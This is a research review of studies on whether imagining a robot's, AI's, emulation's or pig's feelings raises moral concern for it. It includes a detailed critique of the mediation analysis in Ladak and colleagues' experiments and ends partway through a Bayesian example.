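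Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of feeling pleasure than those who imagined moving it (p = .004). They also agreed more with statements that, for example, harming the robot would be morally wrong (p = .039), and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked (p = .031). They were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Repair by the relative made no significant difference to any of these attitudes.

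Tanibe and colleagues explain this by proposing that people understand a moral act as involving someone who acts and someone who benefits or suffers. On this account, people who think they have done a kind deed need a beneficiary, so they credit the robot with a mind that can enjoy being repaired. In the researchers' analysis, the belief that the robot could feel pleasure statistically accounted for the better attitudes. As with Batson's measure of concern, though, participants weren't randomly assigned to hold that belief.

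This exercise is easy to confuse with perspective taking because the paper describes participants as taking "the perspective of an actor", but the actor is the human helper. Nothing in the story prompts readers to imagine what being broken or repaired is like for the robot, so any thought about its feelings is the reader's own inference. Anyone can imagine repairing a machine, but a sceptical reader may find it silly to imagine a robot's feelings, as an imagine-other instruction requires.

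The results need replication with more people. Each version had only about 32 readers, and the researchers recruited them through acquaintances. Helping mattered more for moral rights when participants did it themselves, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .071). The greater usefulness of a repaired robot, compared with a broken one in the next room, can't alone explain the pattern, since the robot was just as useful when the relative repaired it.

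Actual encounters may help too. In *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) found that meeting a robot affected both what people said about robots and their automatic associations. Watching a video recorded by a friend who had met the robot affected only the automatic associations. Like imagined helping, contact gives people a relationship with the robot without requiring them to imagine its inner life.

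### Seeing through a robot's eyes

Embodiment experiments put people most fully in a robot's position. In *Embodiment into a robot increases its acceptability*, Ventre-Dominey, Gibert and colleagues (2019) gave participants a headset that showed the view from a robot's eyes. The robot faced a mirror, so participants saw its face where they would expect their own. When they moved their heads, the robot's head moved with them.

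In two experiments with 16 people each, every participant spent time in one robot that copied their movements and in another that stayed still or moved independently. Participants liked the copying robot more and felt closer to it. This effect was the same whether the robot was a childlike humanoid or looked more like a cartoon character.

Part of the difference in liking arose because people in both experiments liked the unresponsive robot less after the session than before. The comparison condition therefore inflated the apparent benefit, as instructions to stay objective can.

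Two of the same researchers then tried touch instead of movement in *Insights on embodiment induced by visuo-tactile stimulation during robotic telepresence* (Farizon, Dominey and Ventre-Dominey, 2021). An experimenter stroked the participant's face and the robot's face with a paintbrush, either in sync or out of sync. The 24 participants had a stronger sense of occupying the robot when the strokes matched, but they didn't like the robot more or feel closer to it.

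So a sense of being in the robot's body isn't enough to change how people feel about it. When Farizon and colleagues compared the two studies, they found that participants liked the robot least after the mismatched head movements, which suggests that frustration with an unresponsive robot contributed to the original result. But participants felt closest to the robot after the matched movements, so controlling it may have had a separate benefit. Neither study measured moral concern.

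### Stories and voices

A few sentences of biography can affect how people treat even a very simple robot. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) had 101 people watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, then handed them a mallet and told them to strike it. Some had first read that the toy was called Frank, he liked to play and his favourite colour was red. Others had read a more neutral account of an object that had got out of the building and behaved oddly since.

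People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average after reading about Frank and 6.1 seconds after the neutral account, compared with 3.5 seconds without a story. These differences only just reached significance. A story increased the average delay from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds when the toy wasn't moving, but made little difference when it was.

Hesitation is a useful measure because people may not realise that anyone is timing them. But people may hesitate for reasons other than sympathy, such as thinking a toy with a history is more valuable or finding the request stranger. Darling and colleagues found that people who habitually feel more concern for others hesitated longer. Among participants with motionless toys, this link appeared only when there was a story. That suggests empathy, although nobody had asked participants to imagine how Frank felt.

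How a robot tells its own story may also affect people's empathy. In *Socially Assistive Robots as Storytellers that Elicit Empathy* (Spitale, Okamoto and colleagues, 2022), a robot told three stories to each of 46 students, in the first person to half of them and in the third person to the rest. Students who heard the first-person stories felt more empathy and found the robot more humanlike and trustworthy. The abstract reports more empathy for robot characters than for human ones, while the introduction reports the opposite, so the study can't be used to compare the two.

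In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023) had a robot called Pepper talk to itself aloud, simulating the private speech people use to think things through. Listeners could therefore hear the robot's supposed thoughts and didn't need to imagine them. However, the researchers examined trust and how humanlike, likeable and intelligent the robot seemed, not moral concern.

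*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* describes two online experiments on whether seeing a robot exposed to harm would make people warm to it, even if its apparent mind might otherwise put them off. The researchers expected empathy to help, but they also found that showing the robot in a harmful situation had a negative residual effect. An article about an emulation's miserable working life could likewise arouse both sympathy and some aversion.

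### What moves moral concern for AI

Recent research has mostly varied what people believe about an AI instead of asking them to imagine being one. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) examined 14 kinds of AI and found that people thought an AI deserved more moral consideration if they believed it could have experiences. Perceived experience was more than twice as important as perceived agency, the capacity to think and act.

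*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. Some descriptions presented it as sentient, meaning able to sense and feel, and as taking intense pleasure in a cool breeze. Others presented it as autonomous, meaning able to switch itself on and change its own goals. Participants then said whether AIs in general deserve respect and fair treatment.

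Sentience and autonomy each increased moral consideration slightly. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, sentience improved views on how people should treat AIs by about 0.28 standard deviations and autonomy by about 0.24, as estimated from the reported test statistics. Consideration was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and having both did not raise it further than having one. Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful, so emphasising that a machine has its own goals may make people more wary as well as more considerate.

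These results suggest a limit on how much perspective taking could increase moral consideration by making an AI seem sentient. In the experiment that varied only sentience, the description raised the average rating of Corion's sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100, but the two measures of moral consideration rose by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and one of those increases was not quite statistically significant. An instruction to imagine an AI's feelings would surely change beliefs by far less than 63 points. The comparison is imperfect because participants rated Corion's sentience but gave moral opinions about AIs in general, and concern for Corion itself may have risen more.

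A robot's appearance also matters. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier findings that a humanlike body and expressions of emotion increase moral consideration for AI. Ladak and colleagues cite Zhao and Malle (2022), who found that people are more likely to take a robot's perspective when it looks more human. The same perspective-taking instruction might therefore have a larger effect with a humanlike robot than with a box on wheels.

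Ladak and colleagues collected their data on emulations before most people used AI daily, and attitudes may have changed since. The share of Pauketat's participants who worked with AI rose from 12 per cent in the first experiment to 24 per cent in the fourth. Describing Corion as sentient increased support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the last. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT may partly explain these differences, though they also changed how they presented the descriptions.

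As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked people to take the perspective of a chatbot or an AI agent and then measured their moral concern for it, although a small or very recent one could have been missed. Such an experiment would avoid the main problem with the emulation, because participants would know that the target exists and many would have talked to it that day. They would also have a practical interest in not worrying about its welfare, as meat eaters do with pigs.

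## Separating total, indirect and direct effects

In both experiments by Ladak and colleagues, people who imagined the target's feelings reported more empathic concern and more self-other overlap than people who stayed objective. People with more concern and overlap also had better attitudes, yet the two groups' attitudes hardly differed. Ladak and colleagues investigated this with mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into parts. They concluded that perspective taking improved attitudes by increasing concern and overlap, and that staying objective may have improved them about as much in some other way.

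Concern and overlap may affect attitudes, but the same results could appear even if they didn't, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not how much concern or overlap participants felt.

### Four regressions

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment might affect an outcome. In these experiments the treatment is the instruction, the outcome is an attitude, and the mediators are empathic concern and self-other overlap.

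The analysis relies on linear regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs, on average, with one variable while the others stay fixed. Ladak and colleagues ran four regressions for each attitude:

1. The attitude on the instructions. This gives the total effect, which is just the difference between the groups' averages.
2. Empathic concern on the instructions.
3. Self-other overlap on the instructions.
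4. The attitude on the instructions, concern and overlap together. This gives the link between each mediator and the attitude. It also gives the direct effect, the difference that remains between groups when one compares people with equal concern and equal overlap.

An indirect effect is the product of two of these results. If *a* is the effect of the instructions on a mediator and *b* is the link between that mediator and the attitude, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. With two mediators,

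total effect = direct effect + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

This always holds for linear regressions on the same people, whatever the true causes are.

Moral concern for farmed animals is a good example. The figures compare the objective group with the perspective takers, so a negative number means the objective group scored lower. They are on the same scale as the −0.12 discussed with the pig experiment, so each is slightly less than half the corresponding d.

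According to the paper's *Supplemental Materials*, staying objective lowered empathic concern by 0.237, and each unit of empathic concern went with 0.352 more moral concern for farmed animals. The indirect effect through empathic concern is therefore −0.237 × 0.352, or −0.08. For overlap, it is −0.259 × 0.356, or −0.09. The direct effect was +0.13, so the total is

0.13 − 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.04.

Among people with equal concern and overlap, those told to stay objective cared more about farmed animals than those told to imagine the pig's feelings. The difference is about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations), larger than the average effect of perspective taking for human groups.

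The same calculation for emulations gives −0.07 through empathic concern, −0.05 through overlap and +0.14 directly. These add up to 0.02 rather than the published total of 0.03 because of rounding, as the unrounded total is about 0.025.

The table below gives the results for all five attitudes, with the signs for speciesism and substratism reversed so that a negative number always means worse attitudes in the objective group.

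| Attitude | Through concern | Through overlap | Direct | p (direct) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.11 | .075 | −0.06 |
| Moral concern for farmed animals | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.13 | .022 | −0.04 |
| Speciesism (reversed) | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.16 | .021 | 0.04 |
| Moral concern for emulations | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.14 | .008 | 0.03 |
| Substratism (reversed) | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.02 | .702 | −0.07 |

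All ten indirect effects are statistically significant, but none of the total effects is. Each indirect effect is the product of two estimates. Such a product doesn't follow a bell curve, so the usual formulas can be inaccurate, and researchers use bootstrapping instead. Ladak and colleagues drew 10,000 new samples from their own participants, with replacement, and recalculated the product in each. They called an indirect effect significant if the middle 95 per cent of the results excluded zero.

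### Competitive mediation

Zhao, Lynch and Chen (2010), in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny*, use the term competitive mediation for cases where the indirect and direct effects are both significant and have opposite signs. They give a hypothetical example in which making condoms easier to get might make people feel safer, so they have sex with more partners and catch more diseases, but condoms also block infection. If these two effects were about equally strong, making condoms available would hardly change the rate of disease, even though both effects were real.

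Three of the five attitudes meet this definition: moral concern for farmed animals, speciesism, and moral concern for emulations. The attitude toward farmed pigs shows the same pattern, but the direct effect is just short of statistical significance. The direct effect on substratism is close to zero.

An older convention would have ruled out this analysis. In their 1986 guide to mediation, Baron and Kenny told psychologists to look for a mediator only after finding a total effect, since otherwise there seems to be nothing to explain. Zhao and colleagues reject this rule because opposite effects can cancel each other out. They require only a significant indirect effect, and treat any remaining direct effect as a hint that another mediator is missing, probably one that works in the same direction. Ladak and colleagues follow this reasoning when they suggest that objectivity improved attitudes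 through something they didn't measure.

An indirect effect can also be significant without a significant total effect even when the direct and indirect effects don't cancel each other out. Rucker, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology*, simulated experiments in which the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome were both 0.4, and the total effect was 0.2. With 100 people per experiment, about 45 per cent of the experiments without a significant total effect still had a significant indirect effect.

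A study can detect an indirect effect but miss the total effect because the indirect effect is made of two fairly strong links. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so two links of 0.4 are each easy to detect, but a total effect equal to their product, 0.16, usually isn't. Kenny and Judd note in *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* (2014) that the test of the total effect can have much less power than the test of the indirect effect, even when the two effects are the same size.

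This extra power depends on an assumption that the test of the total effect doesn't need. Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, point out that the indirect effect is only trustworthy if no unmeasured variable influences both the mediator and the outcome. They also found that researchers who look for indirect effects only after failing to find a total effect can get far too many false positives. The risk of false positives is less serious here, because Ladak and colleagues registered their predictions about concern and overlap in advance. But they had not predicted that objectivity would help.

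### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment keeps hidden influences from biasing the total effects and the effects of the instructions on the mediators, but it doesn't prevent bias in the link between the mediators and the attitudes. A person who already cares about animals will probably feel more for the pig and also give it more moral weight afterwards, so the two answers will be correlated even if the feeling didn't change the attitude.

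A short derivation shows how much this could matter. Let X be the instruction, with a value of 1 for perspective takers and 0 for the objective group. Let U be a person's standing concern for animals, which they had before the experiment. Suppose that the feeling they report, M, depends on both, while their attitude, Y, depends only on their standing concern:

M = *a*X + U

Y = *b*U

In this imaginary case neither the instruction nor the feeling has any effect on the attitude. But a researcher can't observe U, and only has X, M and Y. The first equation implies that U = M − *a*X. Substituting this into the second gives

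Y = *b*M − *ab*X.

In the fourth regression, the coefficient on the feeling will be *b*, so the indirect effect appears to be *a* × *b*. The coefficient on the instruction will be −*ab*, which looks like a direct effect of the same size and the opposite sign. The total effect is correctly zero. The indirect and direct effects are spurious, but together they look exactly like competitive mediation.

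Suppose that a person's attitude and reported feeling both equal their standing concern, except that the instruction to imagine raises reported feeling by one point. A perspective taker with a standing concern of 4 and an objective reader with a standing concern of 5 then both report a feeling of 5. The regression compares people like these because their feelings match. The objective reader's attitude is one point better because they cared more to begin with, as they had to in order to feel as much without the instruction, but the comparison makes objectivity appear to have helped.

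Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the same intuition with an example about students. Suppose a teacher randomly assigns weekly quizzes to some classes, and two students study for the same number of hours, but only one has quizzes. The one without quizzes probably likes maths more, since they studied that much without being pushed, so they're likely to do better in the exam. Comparing students with equal study hours therefore makes quizzes look harmful. In Simonsohn's simulated data, the mediator carried none of the effect, but the standard analysis attributed all of it to the mediator.

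An unmeasured variable can bias the estimate of an indirect effect, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias. Loeys and colleagues simulated experiments in which such a variable created the whole link between mediator and outcome. The true indirect effect was zero, but the standard estimate was 0.16, and it was more likely to be statistically significant as the sample grew from 25 to 200.

In real life, unlike in the derivation, people's reported feelings also vary for reasons unrelated to their standing concern, such as tiredness or a misread question. This variation would make both apparent effects smaller, but they would still cancel each other out.

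This is an alternative reading of the experiments, and nobody has shown that standing concern produced the indirect effects. But the derivation does show that the direct effects add little evidence of their own. If the instructions have changed people's feelings, feelings are correlated with attitudes, and the total effect is near zero, the direct effect must have the opposite sign from the indirect effect.

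### How much confounding it would take

The truth could easily lie between the two readings. If standing concern accounted for half of the link between feelings and attitudes to farmed animals, the real indirect effect through both mediators together would be −0.09 instead of −0.18. The total effect would stay the same, so the real direct effect would shrink from 0.13 to 0.045. If standing concern accounted for about three quarters of the link, the real direct effect would vanish, leaving no benefit of objectivity to explain.

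One pattern in the pig data fits poorly with the most extreme version of the alternative, in which feelings do nothing. If that were right, the direct and indirect effects should cancel in every comparison, but they didn't cancel in the one between perspective takers and people who got no instructions. Negative numbers again mean worse attitudes than the perspective takers had. The uninstructed group's direct effects were −0.04 for farmed pigs, 0.02 for farmed animals and −0.05 for speciesism. The indirect effects were mostly around −0.04 each, so the totals came to about −0.1. This pattern would appear if imagining the pig's feelings improved attitudes by way of those feelings. But the totals were not significant, and of the six indirect effects, only the two through overlap on farmed animals and speciesism were significant, both barely.

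One result in favour of objectivity doesn't depend on mediation. In the pig experiment, the objective group showed less speciesism than the uninstructed group. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random, so prior concern could explain the difference only by chance. Chance remains a plausible explanation, though, and the equivalent difference in substratism was almost zero (0.008).

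### The checks that Ladak and colleagues ran

Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the mediators and attitudes is correlational and advise caution about reading it as causal. They also repeated their analyses with additional variables to see whether the indirect effects remained.

In one check, they added personal distress as a third mediator. The instructions had not affected distress in either experiment, so there was no significant indirect effect through it. But with distress included, the link between empathic concern and speciesism went from −0.18 to 0.02, and the link between concern and substratism went from −0.26 to 0.01. The indirect effects through concern on these two scales therefore disappeared.

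Ladak and colleagues' figures for the pig experiment show that the indirect effect through concern fell by more than 40 per cent for both farmed pigs (from −0.093 to −0.051) and farmed animals (from −0.083 to −0.049), although both effects were still significant. These figures suggest that, contrary to what the researchers say, the other attitudes in this experiment did show a large reduction of this kind.

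One would expect these drops if some people are more easily moved by suffering, and so report more distress, more concern and better attitudes. But participants rated distress and concern on the same list of emotions, and people who feel one probably tend to feel the other. When two predictors overlap, it's hard to tell which is responsible for a link.

The researchers then controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, education, diet, pet ownership and political views as well as distress. Most indirect effects were only slightly smaller than with distress as the only control, but some that had been borderline were no longer significant.

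The table shows how the three direct effects behind the claim of competitive mediation changed under the various checks. The sign for speciesism is again reversed, and p-values are in brackets.

| Variables added | Farmed animals | Speciesism | Emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 (.022) | 0.16 (.021) | 0.14 (.008) |
| General moral concern | 0.13 (.013) | 0.15 (.019) | 0.14 (.007) |
| Personal distress | 0.11 (.059) | 0.12 (.066) | 0.14 (.010) |
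| Distress and background | 0.11 (.042) | 0.13 (.034) | 0.12 (.028) |

With distress added, only emulations still meet the strict definition of competitive mediation. With both distress and background variables added, farmed animals also meet it, but speciesism doesn't, because neither of its indirect effects is significant any more. These changes don't matter much, since a p-value of .059 is hardly different from one of .042 and the estimates are fairly stable.

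That stability would be more reassuring if the added variables were good measures of standing concern. Diet and pet ownership are related to it, but two meat eaters of the same age and politics can differ greatly in how much they care about pigs. The added variables seem even less relevant to concern for emulations. Nobody asked participants about their attitudes before they read the article, which would have been the most obvious way to measure standing concern.

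Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can estimate an average indirect effect if an assumption called sequential ignorability holds. Roughly, this means that the treatment is as good as random, and that the mediator is too among people with the same treatment and the same measured background. Randomizing the treatment guarantees the first part but not the second, so another check is to calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

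The standard analysis assumes that ρ (rho), the correlation between whatever else affects the mediator and whatever else affects the outcome, is zero. Loeys and colleagues explain that researchers can recalculate the indirect effect for other values of ρ. They want this check to be compulsory, and consider an indirect effect unconvincing if a small ρ makes it non-significant.

Ladak and colleagues don't report such an analysis, but their published averages and correlations allow a rough version. If empathic concern were the only mediator, a ρ of about 0.54 would reduce the indirect effect on moral concern for farmed animals to zero, and a smaller value would make it non-significant. A correlation of 0.54 is high for psychology, but plausible for two sets of answers that the same person gives about animals within a few minutes.

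Changing people's feelings experimentally would give stronger evidence than any of these adjustments, but Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that experiments can't overcome some of the problems in studying mediators.

### From one pig to all animals

Participants read about a single pig or a single emulation. Ladak and colleagues wanted to know how far any benefit would spread to the larger group that individual belongs to. They call this spread superordinate generalisation, a term from Auger and Amiot.

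The indirect effects extended to the broadest group in both experiments, with most of the apparent benefit remaining. Summed across the two mediators, the indirect effect of perspective taking compared with staying objective was about 0.16 for farmed pigs, 0.18 for farmed animals and 0.11 for speciesism, which concerns animals in general. In the other experiment, it was 0.12 for emulations and 0.09 for substratism, which concerns all artificial beings. Ladak and colleagues infer that participants saw the pig and the emulation as representative enough for their feelings to extend to the whole category.

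Only an indirect effect spread to the broader groups. Average attitudes didn't improve toward any group, narrow or broad. Existing concern for animals could also explain the apparent spread, because someone who already cares about animals is likely to feel for this pig and to score low on speciesism. The spread would be a striking result if it held up, since Batson's account is weakest on the step from an individual to a group, and "all animals" is a very large group.

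Ladak and colleagues acknowledge a further problem. Every participant rated every group, so their answers about earlier groups may have influenced their answers about later ones. Someone who has just expressed great concern for farmed pigs may feel obliged to say much the same about farmed animals, but might have answered differently if that had been the only question. A wish to be consistent could explain the almost perfect correlation between these two answers, but so could seeing no real difference between the groups.

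The other reservation is that part of the benefit may not be specific to animals. Ladak and colleagues controlled for general moral concern, measured as the average of participants' ratings for groups other than farmed animals. This reduced the indirect effects in the pig experiment by about a third. For farmed animals, multiplying the published coefficients gives a fall from 0.18 to 0.12. (The tables of indirect effects in the *Supplemental Materials* show smaller reductions, which don't match those coefficients.) The indirect effect on speciesism through empathic concern was no longer significant.

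Ladak and colleagues take this to mean that perspective taking partly made people more concerned about everything. It could also mean that some people give high ratings to whatever they're asked about, including their own emotions, which would be another hidden influence on both mediator and outcome. The indirect effect through empathic concern shrank mostly because the link between concern and attitudes weakened, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

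In the emulation experiment, the same control made almost no difference. A general tendency to care about everything therefore doesn't seem to explain the link between feelings about the emulation and attitudes toward artificial beings. Participants' existing beliefs about machines, such as whether a mind running on a computer could suffer, could still explain it.

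## Explaining the absence of an overall effect

The experiments by Ladak and colleagues don't establish that perspective taking fails to improve attitudes toward pigs or emulations. They could easily have missed an effect as large as the average for human groups. Most of the explanations below assume that the true effect is zero, or at least smaller than for humans, which nobody has shown yet.

### What the experiments can rule out

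The table gives the standardised effect of perspective taking on each attitude, with its 95 per cent interval. The intervals don't appear in the paper, but they follow from its averages, standard deviations and group sizes. Positive numbers mean that perspective takers had better attitudes.

| Attitude | Against no instructions | Against stay objective |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 0.26 (−0.03 to 0.55) | 0.13 (−0.16 to 0.42) |
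| Moral concern for farmed animals | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.45) | 0.09 (−0.20 to 0.38) |
| Speciesism | 0.21 (−0.08 to 0.50) | −0.10 (−0.39 to 0.19) |
| Moral concern for emulations | −0.05 (−0.34 to 0.24) | −0.05 (−0.34 to 0.24) |
| Substratism | 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.44) |

Every interval contains both zero and 0.19, Buonaiuto's average effect for human groups, though one only just includes 0.19. The results are therefore consistent with the perspective-taking instruction having no effect or working as well as it does for human groups.

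Compared with no instructions, perspective taking is unlikely to have increased concern for pigs by as much as the 0.66 that Batson and colleagues found with Harold Mitchell, or to have reduced it enough to matter. For emulations, it is unlikely to have increased moral concern by more than about 0.24, but it could still have reduced it moderately.

With ninety people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.19, that happens about 25 per cent of the time, so two such experiments in a row would both miss it more often than not. The true effect would have to be about 0.42 for an experiment of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. (These figures are also calculations from the group sizes, not results that the paper reports.)

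Ladak and colleagues calculated that 250 people would be enough to detect a small to medium effect in a regression with four predictors. This applies to a test of all four predictors together, and two of them, empathic concern and self-other overlap, are closely related to attitudes regardless of the instructions participants received. The calculation therefore does not reliably indicate the chance of detecting a difference between two of the groups.

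The estimate for pigs (0.26) is about four times as probable if the true effect is 0.19 as it is if the true effect is zero, while the estimate for emulations (−0.05) is about 3.6 times as probable under zero as under 0.19. If the true effect is the same for both targets, the two experiments together provide almost no evidence for one value over the other. The average of the two estimates is 0.10, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.31.

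So chance alone could explain both null results. The other explanations each add a claim about psychology, and they need evidence of their own.

### The article may have moved everyone

The article about the pig may have raised concern in all three groups so much that the instruction could add little. Neither experiment can test this, because neither had a group that read something else.

Other studies make the explanation plausible. In the study by Małecki and colleagues, the scene of animal abuse improved attitudes to animal welfare without any instruction to imagine. Faunalytics' *Reducing Prejudice Can Lead To Dietary Changes*, a research summary for animal advocates, describes an experiment in which people who watched a video cut their consumption of animal products by about 16 per cent more than a control group. The video also had a small effect on speciesist attitudes.

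However, the video seems to have worked partly through perspective taking. According to the summary, perspective taking and a feeling of injustice strongly influenced the result, while awareness of how people routinely treat animals had no significant effect. A moving article might also work by getting readers to imagine the animal's feelings without being told to. Uninstructed readers of the pig article did this to some extent, but less than the perspective takers, so the instruction could still have made a difference.

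Attitudes toward both targets also had room to improve, so even if the article improved everyone's attitudes, the perspective-taking instruction could have improved some people's further. This explanation accounts for the null result only if reading and imagining have largely overlapping effects, so that people who have done one gain little from the other.

Existing data may allow a rough check of whether the pig article raised everyone's moral concern. Participants in the emulation experiment also rated their moral concern for farmed pigs on the same seven-point scale, without having read about a pig. If the article did raise everyone's concern, their ratings should be clearly lower than those in the pig experiment. The paper combines these ratings with others into a measure of general moral concern and doesn't give their average, but Ladak and colleagues have put the data online. The comparison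 would be imperfect because participants weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, and reading about a miserable emulation might itself affect how people feel about pigs. Still, both samples were Americans of similar age from the same website.

### The emulation may have been too distant

Ladak and colleagues propose that instructions help most with moderately distant targets, which would explain why the emulation experiment had the weaker results. An emulation is distant in several ways, since it is socially unfamiliar, belongs to the future, and may never exist. Ladak and colleagues also cite Chambers and Davis (2012), who found that people feel more empathy when they can easily imagine themselves in the target's situation.

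If the emulation was too distant, the instruction should hardly have changed what readers did or felt. Compared with no instructions, perspective taking increased focus on the emulation's feelings by 0.39 standard deviations, empathic concern by 0.14 and overlap by 0.05, versus 0.75, 0.28 and 0.30 for the pig. These differences between the experiments are in the expected direction, but none is statistically significant, and the largest, in focus, has a p-value of about .10.

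The evidence for a curve is even weaker. In McAuliffe's pooled experiments on humans, concern was 0.08 higher with the instruction to imagine than with no instructions. The estimates were 0.28 for the pig and 0.14 for the emulation, so the three rise and then fall. But all three confidence intervals include every value between −0.02 and 0.17, so a flat line also fits.

Distance does not explain the result for the pig. Readers could imagine its feelings, and did so more when instructed to, but their attitudes did not reliably improve. Even for the emulation, distance is hard to distinguish from disbelief. Participants found the article hard to believe, and a copied human mind may be fairly easy to imagine but hard to take seriously.

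### Detached readers may have reasoned their way to concern

Ladak and colleagues suggest that staying objective also improved readers' moral attitudes. Most people have spent little time thinking about what they owe to pigs or artificial minds. Detached readers may be better able to think this through, and may conclude that species or substrate doesn't matter morally. They cite work by Paxton and colleagues showing that moral reasoning can override intuitive judgements. If they are right, the two groups ended up with similar attitudes because feeling more helped perspective takers about as much as thinking more helped objective readers.

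The natural way to test this explanation is to compare the objective group with people who got no instructions. Objective readers scored 0.32 standard deviations better on speciesism, 0.13 better on concern for farmed pigs and 0.07 better on concern for farmed animals. In the emulation experiment, the differences on both attitude measures were almost exactly zero. This fits the explanation poorly, because people have presumably thought less about emulations than about pigs, so reflection should have improved their attitudes more. The positive direct effects in the mediation analysis add little support for the explanation, since participants' existing concern could have produced them.

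The instruction also didn't ask anyone to reason, only to stay detached, which a reader could do by skimming.

Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They told some people that emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to rely on it. They gave others the same instructions about reason. They then asked everyone to choose between humans and animals, or between dogs and other animals.

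In the first experiment, 660 Americans said which of two beings they would rather help if they could help only one. The choice was between a human and a highly intelligent chimpanzee, or between a dog and a pig. In the second, 508 people divided a hypothetical $100 between two charities. In the third, 435 people faced the same kind of dilemma as in the first, with chimpanzees, elephants and pigs on one side and either humans or dogs on the other. In the table, a score of 4 on the seven-point scale means flipping a coin, and higher scores favour the human or the dog.

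| Experiment | Choice | Relying on emotion | Relying on reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scale of 1 to 7) | Human over chimpanzee | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| 1 (scale of 1 to 7) | Dog over pig | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| 2 (dollars out of 100) | Humans over animals | 55.20 | 72.86 |
| 2 (dollars out of 100) | Dogs over pigs | 74.36 | 63.31 |
| 3 (scale of 1 to 7) | Human over three animals | 5.70 | 6.17 |
| 3 (scale of 1 to 7) | Dog over three animals | 5.16 | 4.29 |

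Reasoning therefore strengthened people's preference for humans over animals but weakened their preference for dogs over other animals.

Caviola and Capraro explain this by distinguishing how much people like an animal from how much moral status they think it deserves. In the second experiment, people liked humans and animals about equally (4.11 on a scale where 4 means no difference) but thought humans deserved much higher moral status (5.25). They liked dogs far more than pigs (5.70) but thought dogs deserved only slightly higher moral status (4.48). Liking predicted donations better among people who relied on emotion, and moral status predicted them better among people who relied on reason. So when people reason, they rely on their beliefs about moral status, which rank humans well above animals but dogs only slightly above pigs.

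Caviola and Capraro's findings count against the idea that detached readers reasoned their way to less speciesism. On the speciesism scale, people compare animals with humans, and reasoning strengthened the preference for humans in that comparison. In two supplementary studies that used the same scale, people who relied on emotion were less speciesist than people who relied on reason. In a supplementary study with an unprompted control group, emotion reduced the preference for humans over animals and reason increased it. Caviola and Capraro conclude that deliberation can be counterproductive when the aim is to reduce this preference. Yet in the pig experiment, the objective group had the lowest speciesism score of the three.

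The results can be reconciled. Ladak and colleagues asked participants to stay detached while reading, whereas Caviola and Capraro asked participants to rely on reason while answering. Caviola and Capraro's participants also hadn't read about a pig's confinement beforehand, and reasoning about newly learned facts may lead to different conclusions than reasoning about animals in general. A narrower version of the objectivity explanation could also hold. Participants in the pig experiment rated their concern for dogs and farmed pigs in the same set of questions, and detached readers who noticed the contrast might have raised their rating for pigs. That would explain a benefit for pigs, but not the larger one on the speciesism scale.

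Caviola and Capraro's experiments have weaknesses too. They excluded 265 of their 1,868 recruits for failing a check on the instructions, and excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison. As they acknowledge, participants may also have given the answers they thought an emotional or a rational person would give. But they found that even unprompted participants were more speciesist if they said they had thought deliberatively. Overall, the evidence counts against the objectivity explanation, and the lower speciesism score it was meant to explain may be due to chance.

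### People may defend themselves

Imagining a pig's suffering is unpleasant, and caring about it would be inconvenient for most people. They might protect themselves by turning their attention away or deciding that the pig's mind is too simple for it to suffer much. Either response could cancel the benefit of imagining its feelings.

The *Supplemental Materials* don't support the explanation that perspective taking distressed people and so made them care less. Perspective takers reported about 0.22 standard deviations more distress than the objective group and 0.17 more than the uninstructed group, but neither difference was significant. Among people with equal empathic concern and overlap, more distressed people had *more* moral concern for pigs and were less speciesist.

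Low distress ratings don't rule out avoidance, because someone who stops imagining early enough may never become distressed. But perspective takers reported focusing on the pig's feelings more than any other group did, so they don't seem to have stopped imagining the pig's experience.

The idea that people play down animal minds has more evidence behind it. *Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,417 people that tested whether they respond fairly to evidence about what animals can think and feel. In the first studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely pigs were to have capacities such as empathy or planning. For each capacity, they then saw a hint that pigs do or don't have it, knowing that two thirds of the hints were accurate, and rated the likelihood again.

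Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the correct second answer. Suppose that someone starts out 60 per cent sure that pigs have empathy and gets a hint that they do. The new probability should be

(0.60 × 2/3) ÷ (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75.

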